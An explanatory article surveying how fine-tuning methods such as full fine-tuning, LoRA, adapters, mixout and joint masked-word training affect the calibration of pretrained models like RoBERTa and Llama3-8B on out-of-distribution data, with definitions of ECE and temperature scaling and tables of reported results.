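# How the choice of fine-tuning method affects the calibration of pretrained models on out-of-distribution data

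## Calibration, pretraining and the ways to fine-tune a model

A pretrained model is a neural network already trained on a large, general collection of text or images. Someone who wants to use it for a specific task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, usually fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for that task. Fine-tuning can change all of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), change only those in the last layer, or leave the old weights alone and add a few new ones. The choice affects both how often the model gives the right answer and the probability it assigns to each answer.

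People act on those probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a case should go to a human doctor whenever the network's confidence is low. This works only if low-confidence predictions are often wrong. A hospital that installs such a system will feed it images from its own scanners and patients, which may look quite different from the images in the fine-tuning set. Probabilities that were accurate in the laboratory can then be far too high.

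### Measuring calibration

A classifier gives a probability to every class and chooses the class with the highest one. That highest probability is its confidence. A model is calibrated when confidence agrees with the share of right answers, so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

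where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), gets around the problem by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, often 10 or 15 of them. For each bin one takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy, and then averages these distances, giving larger bins more weight:

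$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of all predictions.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins: 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 48 right in the first bin (80%) and 24 right in the second (60%), so confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points in the first bin and 0 in the second. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

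ECE has no direction: a timid model and a boastful one can have the same score. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set, supplies the direction. In the example mean confidence is 78% and accuracy 72%, so the gap is +6 points, and the plus sign means that the model is overconfident on average. The two numbers coincide here only because neither bin is underconfident. If 30 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, accuracy would have been 78% and the signed gap zero, while ECE would have doubled to 12 points. Overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in the other cancel in the signed gap and add up in ECE. (ECE has weaknesses too, among them its dependence on where one draws the bins.)

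A third measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), does not use bins. It is the average, over all test examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, whether or not it chose that answer. An example's term in this average is 0.11 if the correct answer got a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it got 0.5, and 4.6 if it got 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. In expectation, NLL is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. But a model can also lower its NLL by getting more answers right, so a lower NLL alone does not show that its probabilities are better calibrated.

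### Logits and temperature scaling

A network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer computes one score per class, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes and a logit difference of 2, the leading class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Doubling both logits raises the difference to 4 and the probability to 0.98, but the model still chooses the same class. Changing the overall size of the logits, the logit scale, therefore changes the model's confidence without affecting its accuracy.

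Ordinary training tends to raise a network's confidence. Most classifiers are trained to minimise NLL, under the name of cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident in those predictions. Guo and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the overconfidence they observed in 2017. Late in the training of a 110-layer image network, they saw NLL on test images get worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were becoming less accurate even though it was classifying more images correctly. Something similar can be expected in fine-tuning, where a very large network is often trained on a small dataset that it can fit almost completely.

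Temperature scaling adjusts the network's confidence after training by dividing all logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. At temperature 2, the logit difference of 2 in the example shrinks to 1, and the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect. The chosen $T$ is the value that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples that the network has not trained on. Since dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, the network's answers stay the same. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 points to 1.3. They assumed, though, that the examples used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution.

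### Data from the same source and data from another

In-distribution data are new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning set. Out-of-distribution data, as the term is used here, come from a different source but involve the same task and the same possible answers. The term also commonly refers to inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a chair shown to a classifier of dog breeds. A good system should reject such an input, and calibration as defined above does not apply to it because no answer could be right.

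In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) used three pairs of datasets to test models on data from a different source than their training data. In the first pair, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, which contains similar sentence pairs from several other genres of text. In the second, they were trained to recognise paraphrases among questions from Quora and tested on posts from Twitter. In the third, they were trained on SWAG to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a situation, and tested on HellaSWAG, whose makers chose its examples to be difficult for pretrained models.

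These pairs also show how temperature scaling performs when its assumption fails. For BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019, the best temperature on in-distribution data was between 0.99 and 1.39. On the Twitter data it would have been 2.8 or 2.9, and on HellaSWAG 2.8 for RoBERTa and 3.6 for BERT. A temperature fitted in-distribution still helped on MNLI, where it roughly halved BERT's ECE from 7.0 to 3.6 points, but on HellaSWAG it left the ECE almost unchanged (12.6 points before, 12.8 after). One can fit the temperature on data from the new source, but that requires labelled examples, which are often unavailable. The model's calibration before any such correction therefore matters, and that depends first of all on its pretraining.

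### How pretraining affects calibration

The earliest of the main results concerns data without any shift. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) responded to a claim from the year before that pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, speeds up later training but does not improve accuracy on large datasets. They trained one kind of image network from scratch and also fine-tuned it from ImageNet weights, updating the whole network in both cases. They measured calibration with a form of ECE whose bins adapt to the data. Pretraining reduced the error from 2.9 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, from 10.3 to 2.5 on CIFAR-100, and from 7.0 to 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

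These differences are large, and they hardly depended on the choice of pretraining images. On CIFAR-10, a network pretrained on photographs of places did almost as well as one pretrained on ImageNet. But the pretrained networks went through the CIFAR training images only 10 times, at a low learning rate, while the others went through them 100 times. Some of the gain may come from stopping before the networks became overconfident.

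Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested text models on shifted data, measuring accuracy rather than ECE. Transformers are the type of network behind BERT, RoBERTa and today's large language models. On a task of judging how similar two sentences are, an older type of text network without such pretraining lost over 35% of its performance when the sentences came from another kind of text, while RoBERTa's score rose slightly. A second experiment measured how confident classifiers of film reviews were when given text unrelated to films, such as newsgroup posts about computer hardware. Many of the older models were more confident about the newsgroup posts than about the reviews. The pretrained models were usually less confident about the posts, as they should be, although the two ranges of confidence still overlapped a good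 deal. Larger versions of BERT lost as much accuracy under shift as smaller ones, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data, was more robust to the shift than the large BERT.

Desai and Durrett measured ECE under shift directly. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with two older models, DA and ESIM, which start from pretrained word vectors but are otherwise trained from scratch. The table gives results on the out-of-distribution dataset in each pair, without temperature scaling and averaged over five runs.

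| Model | Parameters | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI ECE (points) | Twitter accuracy (%) | Twitter ECE (points) | HellaSWAG accuracy (%) | HellaSWAG ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 382,000 | 57.12 | 8.79 | 83.36 | 9.79 | 32.48 | 40.37 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 60.91 | 12.78 | 84.00 | 8.38 | 32.08 | 19.57 |
| BERT | 110 million | 73.52 | 7.03 | 87.63 | 8.51 | 34.48 | 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 78.79 | 3.62 | 86.72 | 9.55 | 41.68 | 11.93 |

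The pretrained models are clearly better calibrated on MNLI and HellaSWAG, but ESIM has the lowest ECE of the four models on the Twitter data, by a small margin. The HellaSWAG results are perhaps the most informative, because BERT's accuracy is only 2 points higher than ESIM's while its ECE is 7 points lower. Most of that difference in ECE must come from how confident the two models are. The comparison cannot establish whether pretraining is the cause, since BERT also has nearly 30 times as many parameters as ESIM and a different architecture.

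In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two for images. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including reading mammograms and grading eye disease, and tested them on real changes of source, such as a different scanner or tissue-staining method. Models fine-tuned from large general-purpose pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, even when the latter were given a strong correction after training. The researchers also compared models of different sizes and attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than size.

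Among pretrained models, larger ones do seem to be better calibrated on out-of-distribution data. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models, with 3 million to 600 million parameters, under nearly the same protocol. They held out one domain of each dataset for testing, such as the paintings in a set that also has photographs, cartoons and sketches. ECE on the held-out domain fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It was also lower when the same architecture had been pretrained on more images, for example 14 million instead of 1.4 million. The effect of size is the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found in-distribution, where deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated.

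VGG and MLP-Mixer, two older or less common model families, do not follow this rule, and the EfficientNet family, which an automatic search had tuned for ImageNet accuracy, was poorly calibrated on the new domains. CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and was tested without fine-tuning, was worse calibrated with a larger image network. Accuracy on the left-out domain also rose with size in most families, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in ECE comes from better confidence estimates and how much from fewer mistakes.

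A model's ECE can be low under shift because the shift offsets existing underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with heavy pretraining (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. The recent models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older Vision Transformer. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, the ECE of the recent models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six models, which offset the underconfidence of the recent ones. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand can therefore increase ECE under shift. When Hekler and colleagues applied temperature scaling to EVA and then tested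 it on heavily corrupted images, its ECE was up to 3.4 points higher than without the correction. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) would show the movement from negative towards zero or past it, whereas ECE shows only a decline. The recent models also differ from the older ones in architecture and training recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

A network pretrained on satellite images can be worse calibrated on satellite tasks than a general-purpose one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares frozen networks, each with a newly trained last layer, on corrupted images. Those pretrained on Earth-observation data had a higher ECE than the general-purpose ones in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, always because they were overconfident. The networks also differ in design and capacity, so the pretraining data may not be the cause.

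The evidence that pretraining helps calibration under shift is fairly good, with exceptions. But nearly all of it compares pretrained models with unpretrained ones, or large models with small ones, while keeping the fine-tuning method roughly constant, so there is little evidence on which methods preserve the advantage. Another result from Desai and Durrett shows that the method matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa again from the same pretrained weights, this time with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class at 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other classes. ECE fell from 11.9 points to 2.1 on the out-of-distribution HellaSWAG data, but rose from 1.8 to 8.8 on the in-distribution SWAG data. Because fine-tuning can change calibration this much, a model that is well calibrated on its pretraining task, which for RoBERTa is filling in hidden words,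 may not be well calibrated after fine-tuning.

### Six ways to adapt a model

A classifier can be split into two parts. The pretrained layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, its features, and a final linear layer, the head, turns the features into logits. A pretrained network seldom has a head for the new task. Most of the methods below differ in how they supply one and in how much they let the features change.

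Full fine-tuning updates all the model's parameters together. The features start from their pretrained values, and the head usually starts from random numbers or zeros (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*). With CLIP, full fine-tuning can instead start from a "zero-shot" head, which CLIP's text network produces by converting phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into vectors, one per class.

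Linear probing trains only the head and freezes all pretrained layers, so an input has the same features before and after training. The head again starts from random numbers or zeros, but the starting point matters much less here because the features do not change while the head is still poor.

LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) first trains a head on frozen features, then unfreezes the whole model and continues training from that head. Kumar and colleagues point out that the first stage needs little computing, so the whole procedure takes about as much as full fine-tuning alone.

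Weight interpolation adds a step after fine-tuning that involves no training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced it for models like CLIP under the name WiSE-FT: fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, then take a weighted average of each original weight $\theta_0$ and its fine-tuned counterpart $\theta_1$,

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, no slower than either of the two. Both ends of the average need a head. CLIP has its zero-shot head; for networks that lack one, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linear-probed model with an LP-FT model.

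LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. *LoRA* (2021) proposed the method because retraining all 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 for every new task was too expensive. The addition to a weight matrix $W_0$ is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with an inner dimension of 8 hold 65,536 in total. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training starts from the unaltered pretrained model. A language model that answers by producing text can keep its pretrained output layer as the head, but a classifier on top of a model like RoBERTa needs a new one.

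Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), begins where LoRA ends. It keeps the trained adapter and the head as they are and estimates how uncertain the adapter weights are, given the training data. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) sets out the steps. One treats the adapter weights as draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the trained values $\hat\theta$ and whose covariance is

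$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $F$ measures how strongly the training data constrain each direction in the space of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how tightly the prior concentrates the weights around zero. Weights that the data hardly constrain get a large variance. For a new input, one then approximates the logits as a linear function of the adapter weights, with slopes $J$. This makes the logits Gaussian too, with the trained model's logits as their mean and $J \Sigma J^{\top}$ as their covariance. Finally, one draws many sets of logits from this distribution, applies softmax to each and averages the probabilities.

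The averaging lowers confidence. In the two-class example, a logit difference of 2 gave a confidence of 0.88. If half the draws for an input were 0 and half were 4, the probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.98, and their average 0.74. For an input whose draws were all close to 2, confidence would stay near 0.88. Temperature scaling cannot distinguish between these two inputs, because it divides the logits of every input by the same number.

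## RoBERTa text classifiers: full fine-tuning against adapters and regularisation

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) compares fine-tuning methods, all on RoBERTa and the same three dataset pairs, which come from Desai and Durrett. Its hypothesis is that a pretrained language model is already well calibrated and that full fine-tuning destroys this calibration, so methods that keep the model closer to its pretrained state should calibrate it better on data from a new source.

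### RoBERTa before and during fine-tuning

He and colleagues first tested RoBERTa on its pretraining task, predicting hidden words in a text. For each hidden word, the model gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary of about 50,000, so ECE can be computed as for any other classifier. They hid 15%, 30% or 50% of the words in seven collections of text: the six datasets from the three pairs and WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles that they count among RoBERTa's pretraining data. At 15%, the rate used in pretraining, ECE ranged from 2.68 points on MNLI to 7.52 on the Twitter data. At 50%, it was only 0.4 to 3.0 points higher, and the worst value was 10.12, again on Twitter.

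The pretrained model is well calibrated, which is perhaps not surprising. Pretraining minimises NLL over far more text than the model can memorise, so overconfidence would do little to reduce the loss. But good calibration in predicting masked words doesn't guarantee good calibration in classification. On HellaSWAG, the pretrained model has an ECE of about 3 points when predicting masked words, while the fully fine-tuned classifier has an ECE of almost 9.

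They then fully fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases among 364,000 pairs of Quora questions, and tracked its mean confidence on held-out Quora pairs, Twitter pairs and Wikipedia passages from WikiText. A Wikipedia passage is not a pair of questions, so neither answer can be right and confidence should stay near 50%. Confidence rose on all three datasets during training. It was always highest on the Wikipedia passages, where it reached nearly 100% after three epochs (passes through the training set). On the Twitter pairs, where ECE does apply, confidence exceeded accuracy by more than it did on Quora.

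In two-dimensional plots of the model's internal representations, texts from different sources are easy to tell apart before fine-tuning and much harder afterwards. If a classifier represents a Wikipedia passage in much the same way as a pair of questions, it has no basis for assigning the passage lower confidence. However, such plots can distort distances, so they are only a weak test of the hypothesis.

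Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found similar behaviour in BERT in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained it on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and compared it with a small network without BERT's pretraining. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%), but its in-distribution ECE was 9.5 points against 4.0, and it was often very confident about posts from the five topics left out of training. They attributed this to overfitting a small labelled dataset, rather than to forgetting.

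### How each method limits change

He and colleagues tried three methods that freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of new ones together with the head. LoRA adds low-rank matrices to the weights of the attention layers, where each word's representation draws on those of the other words. The adapter, a design from 2019, adds a small network after each sub-layer to pass the representation through a narrow layer and expand it again. Prefix tuning adds a few trainable vectors to each attention layer, as if there were extra words in front of the text. All three methods limit how many weights training can adjust, but they don't directly limit how far the features can move, since a few new weights with large values can change the features a great deal.

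Two other methods train all the weights but hold them near their starting point. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Decay towards the pretrained weights pulls them towards their old values $w_0$ instead, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights more strongly toward their pretrained values. He et al. chose 10 for SNLI, 20 for Quora and 1 for SWAG. Mixout also uses the pretrained values, but applies them at random. At each training step it replaces each weight with its pretrained value with some probability, here 0.9, so the network has to solve the task with about nine tenths of its weights at their pretrained values.

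Their own method, joint training, constrains what the model predicts and leaves the weights free. While the model learns the classification task it also keeps filling in hidden words, and the two losses are added:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \beta\,\lVert g(x)\rVert.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$ is the loss on the hidden words and $g(x)$ is the features. The last term penalises large features and so discourages large logits. One version takes the text for the word task from the classification dataset. The other takes it from WikiText and also trains the model to match the probabilities that the original RoBERTa gives to each hidden word (distillation).

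### Calibration on the shifted test sets

Models were fine-tuned with each method for three epochs on SNLI, Quora or SWAG, then tested on about 5,000 examples from the other dataset in the pair. The figures are averages over five runs, with ECE computed using ten bins and no temperature scaling.

| Method | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI ECE (points) | Twitter accuracy (%) | Twitter ECE (points) | HellaSWAG accuracy (%) | HellaSWAG ECE (points) |
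|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.87 | 4.06 | 86.15 | 10.09 | 42.99 | 8.80 |
| Adapter | 79.17 | 1.98 | 85.63 | 9.84 | 43.94 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 77.52 | 1.70 | 85.51 | 8.55 | 43.17 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 76.09 | 1.53 | 85.26 | 8.02 | 42.86 | 5.76 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 78.35 | 0.87 | 85.28 | 8.01 | 42.73 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 78.82 | 1.14 | 83.69 | 5.75 | 45.15 | 7.52 |
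| Joint training, task text | 79.85 | 1.26 | 86.67 | 6.49 | 43.75 | 7.64 |
| Joint training, WikiText | 79.36 | 1.20 | 86.50 | 1.27 | 44.78 | 5.23 |

The alternatives have a lower ECE than full fine-tuning in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The improvement is clearest on MNLI, where every alternative at least halves the ECE. Most gains on Twitter are modest. The adapter lowers ECE by 0.25 points, which is less than the variation between runs, and LoRA still has an ECE of 8.55. Only joint training with WikiText calibrates the model well on Twitter, with an ECE of 1.27 and no loss of accuracy.

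The adapter on HellaSWAG is the exception, with an ECE of 11.13 points. It freezes the same weights as LoRA but has more than twice the ECE, which counts against any simple rule that frozen weights protect calibration.

Details of the training procedure matter about as much as the choice of method. Desai and Durrett measured an ECE of 11.93 points for fully fine-tuned RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, while He and colleagues measured 8.80. Both used the same model and data, but He and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training and did not cap the size of the gradients. The resulting difference of 3.1 points is larger than four of the six gains in the HellaSWAG column.

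He and colleagues also tuned the methods unequally. They chose the settings for joint training using validation data from both the original and the new source, but for LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning they picked the learning rate that gave the highest in-distribution accuracy. Someone without labelled data from the new source could not tune joint training this way, and might not reach 1.27 points.

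### Forgetting or a poorer fit

Full fine-tuning may, as He and colleagues believe, overwrite features that help the model recognise unfamiliar input. (The next section works through a proof that fine-tuning distorts features in a simple linear model.) Alternatively, a constrained method may fit the training data less closely, produce smaller logits and so be less confident on all inputs. This would lower ECE wherever full fine-tuning is overconfident, even if pretrained knowledge played no role. It should also worsen calibration where full fine-tuning was already well calibrated. The in-distribution results allow a partial test of this second explanation.

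| Method | SNLI accuracy (%) | SNLI ECE (points) | Quora accuracy (%) | Quora ECE (points) | SWAG accuracy (%) | SWAG ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.89 | 2.21 | 91.26 | 2.44 | 83.98 | 1.38 |
| Adapter | 91.30 | 1.32 | 90.18 | 1.37 | 82.37 | 3.25 |
| LoRA | 89.86 | 1.28 | 88.54 | 1.05 | 80.01 | 5.12 |
| Prefix tuning | 89.08 | 1.68 | 87.67 | 1.46 | 80.66 | 4.20 |
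| Decay towards pretrained weights | 91.09 | 1.71 | 89.95 | 1.25 | 84.15 | 1.29 |
| Mixout | 90.70 | 1.70 | 89.77 | 1.17 | 83.17 | 0.78 |
| Joint training, task text | 91.95 | 0.67 | 90.42 | 0.57 | 84.49 | 0.91 |
| Joint training, WikiText | 91.74 | 1.09 | 90.50 | 0.91 | 83.51 | 1.94 |

The five methods that constrain the weights or limit their number do seem to fit less well. Their in-distribution accuracy is below that of full fine-tuning in 14 of 15 cases. The exception is decay towards the pretrained weights on SWAG, where the pull was weakest. In that case the benefit on HellaSWAG also nearly disappears (8.21 points against 8.80, a difference within the variation between runs).

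LoRA's result on SWAG looks even more like poor fit. Its accuracy is 4 points below that of full fine-tuning, a larger gap than on the other two tasks, and SWAG has by far the smallest training set, so LoRA had the fewest training steps there over three epochs. Its in-distribution ECE is 5.12 points, against 1.38 for full fine-tuning. He and colleagues do not give the direction of the error, but mean confidence can never differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. LoRA's mean confidence on HellaSWAG was therefore at most 47.6%. Full fine-tuning had almost the same accuracy there and, if it was overconfident in every bin, a mean confidence of 51.8%. So LoRA's advantage on HellaSWAG very likely comes from lower confidence. If LoRA was underconfident on SWAG, its mean confidence there was about 75%, some 9 points below that of full fine-tuning.

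In that case LoRA did on this task roughly what label smoothing did for Desai and Durrett, who also saw ECE fall on HellaSWAG and rise on SWAG. Label smoothing is not thought to work by preserving pretrained features, so LoRA's result need not be explained that way either. The adapter would fit the same account if it was overconfident on SWAG and therefore even more overconfident on HellaSWAG. The signed gaps between confidence and accuracy would settle this, but the paper does not report them.

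In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) measured confidence in a single run of RoBERTa on SNLI. Mean confidence was 96% after full fine-tuning, 80% with LoRA of rank 16 (the inner dimension of its matrices) and 76% with rank 4. The LoRA models were less confident but worse calibrated, with an ECE of about 15 points for both, against 1.8 for full fine-tuning. The comparison puts LoRA at a disadvantage because Steele used the same learning rate for every method, whereas He and colleagues gave LoRA one 10 to 20 times higher than for full fine-tuning. The numbers also probably describe examples from the training set, because a confidence of 96% with an ECE of 1.8 requires an accuracy of at least 94%, and the fully fine-tuned model reached only 67% on validation data. The run does support the premise that LoRA can fit the training data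 less closely and be less confident as a result.

The calibration gains from joint training are harder to attribute to a uniform reduction in confidence. On SNLI and MNLI, the version that uses only the task's own text nearly matches the accuracy of full fine-tuning and cuts ECE from 2.21 to 0.67 points in-distribution and from 4.06 to 1.26 under shift. The Quora and Twitter results are stronger evidence. With WikiText, joint training has an ECE of 0.91 points on Quora and 1.27 on Twitter. Uniformly reducing the confidence of a fully fine-tuned model is unlikely to achieve both. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, the Twitter data needed a much higher temperature than the in-distribution data, so a model softened enough for Twitter would have been underconfident on Quora. Joint training must have lowered confidence by different amounts on the two datasets.

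It is less certain that joint training improved calibration by preserving old features. When He and colleagues gave masked-word prediction more weight, the features stayed closer to those of the pretrained model and ECE fell, which fits their hypothesis. Accuracy changed little until the weight became too large. But on Twitter the kind of text used for joint training made the largest difference. ECE was 6.49 points with Quora text and 2.86 with WikiText, and distillation then lowered it to 1.27. WikiText is both more varied and familiar from pretraining, so separating the two effects would require joint training on varied text that RoBERTa had never seen. The penalty on large features also complicates the explanation, because He and colleagues compare its effect to temperature scaling, although it did little when they added it to ordinary full fine-tuning.

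*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) provides direct evidence on whether LoRA forgets less for reasons other than poor fit. Language models were trained on programming or mathematics and then tested on general common sense and science. After instruction tuning on code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% on these tests and a LoRA model of rank 64 scored 50.9%. On mathematics, with rank 256, the difference was under 1 point. However, the LoRA models had often learned less of the subject they were trained on.

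Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, avoided that difficulty by comparing RoBERTa models with equal accuracy on six classification tasks. They measured forgetting as the loss on a sample of pretraining text, and LoRA still forgot less on every task. However, some choices of learning rate and scaling factor made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning at nearly the same task accuracy, so freezing the pretrained weights does not guarantee that a model retains what it learned in pretraining. They traced the forgetting to directions in the tuned weight matrices that have a strong effect and are unlike any in the pretrained matrices. Shrinking these directions after training recovered much of the lost ability to predict pretraining text and reduced task performance only slightly.

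Shuttleworth and colleagues did not measure calibration, so the evidence linking forgetting to overconfidence comes mainly from joint training. A poorer fit seems to explain at least part of the lower ECE for LoRA and prefix tuning, and perhaps all of it on SWAG. A fairer test would train models with LoRA and full fine-tuning to the same training loss, correct both with a temperature fitted in-distribution, and then compare their calibration on the new source.

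### Larger language models

RoBERTa is small by current standards, and the pattern has not been cleanly confirmed in models with billions of parameters. The closest comparison is in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On held-out ARC-Challenge questions, LoRA had an accuracy of 81.4% and an ECE of 16.5 points, while full fine-tuning had an accuracy of 66.8% and an ECE of 29.8 points.

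For the shifted tests, the LoRA model was trained on 4,452 questions from OpenBookQA, another science dataset, whereas the fully fine-tuned model was trained on 1,119 from ARC-Challenge. The test sets are the easy part of ARC and three subject areas from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Test set | LoRA accuracy (%) | LoRA ECE (points) | Full fine-tuning accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning ECE (points) |
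|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.10 | 13.50 | 74.87 | 22.63 |
| Business | 79.20 | 18.40 | 72.31 | 22.29 |
| History | 77.63 | 19.22 | 64.52 | 30.29 |
| Psychology | 73.47 | 23.38 | 55.57 | 40.19 |

LoRA has the lower ECE on all four test sets, as it did with RoBERTa, but apparently for a different reason. If both models are overconfident in every bin, which is plausible with errors this large, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That gives about 97% for LoRA on every test set and between 94.6% and 97.5% for full fine-tuning. LoRA was more accurate but no less confident, including on ARC-Challenge, where both methods had the same training data. With RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, by contrast, the two methods had equal accuracy but different confidence.

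Full fine-tuning may have damaged the model's knowledge of the subjects without reducing its confidence, which would be a kind of forgetting. It may also have had poor settings, since the learning rates, schedules and batch sizes also differed. LoRA was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 13 to 23 points. It can be badly overconfident on small datasets, as the LLaMA2-7B experiments below show in more detail.

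Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that forgetting is the main cause of overconfidence. They sorted training questions into those that Llama3-8B already answered reliably and those it never got right, then built training sets of equal size with different mixtures of the two. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, both in-distribution and on other datasets. When the model was trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. The same pattern appeared with full fine-tuning. Known questions harmed calibration most, although they should change the model's knowledge least. This fits better with Guo and colleagues' explanation, in which confidence keeps growing after the model gets the answers right.

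Comparisons without a distribution shift show no consistent calibration advantage for either LoRA or full fine-tuning. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compared the two methods on hate-speech classifiers built on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Calibration was about the same, and LoRA's predictions tended to cluster near 0 and 1, whereas a poorer fit would have made them less confident. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about technical documents. Confidence predicted correctness no better after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. But LoRA had improved the models' answers by only 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, so fine-tuning had made little difference that could show up in calibration.

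Even for RoBERTa, the in-distribution results are mixed. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on six language tasks. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, LoRA had half the ECE of full fine-tuning (3.6 points against 7.2). Full fine-tuning was slightly better on SST-2, a set of film reviews (3.5 points against 4.6), and also better on RTE, a small inference dataset (10.4 against 12.4), though the RTE results varied widely between runs.

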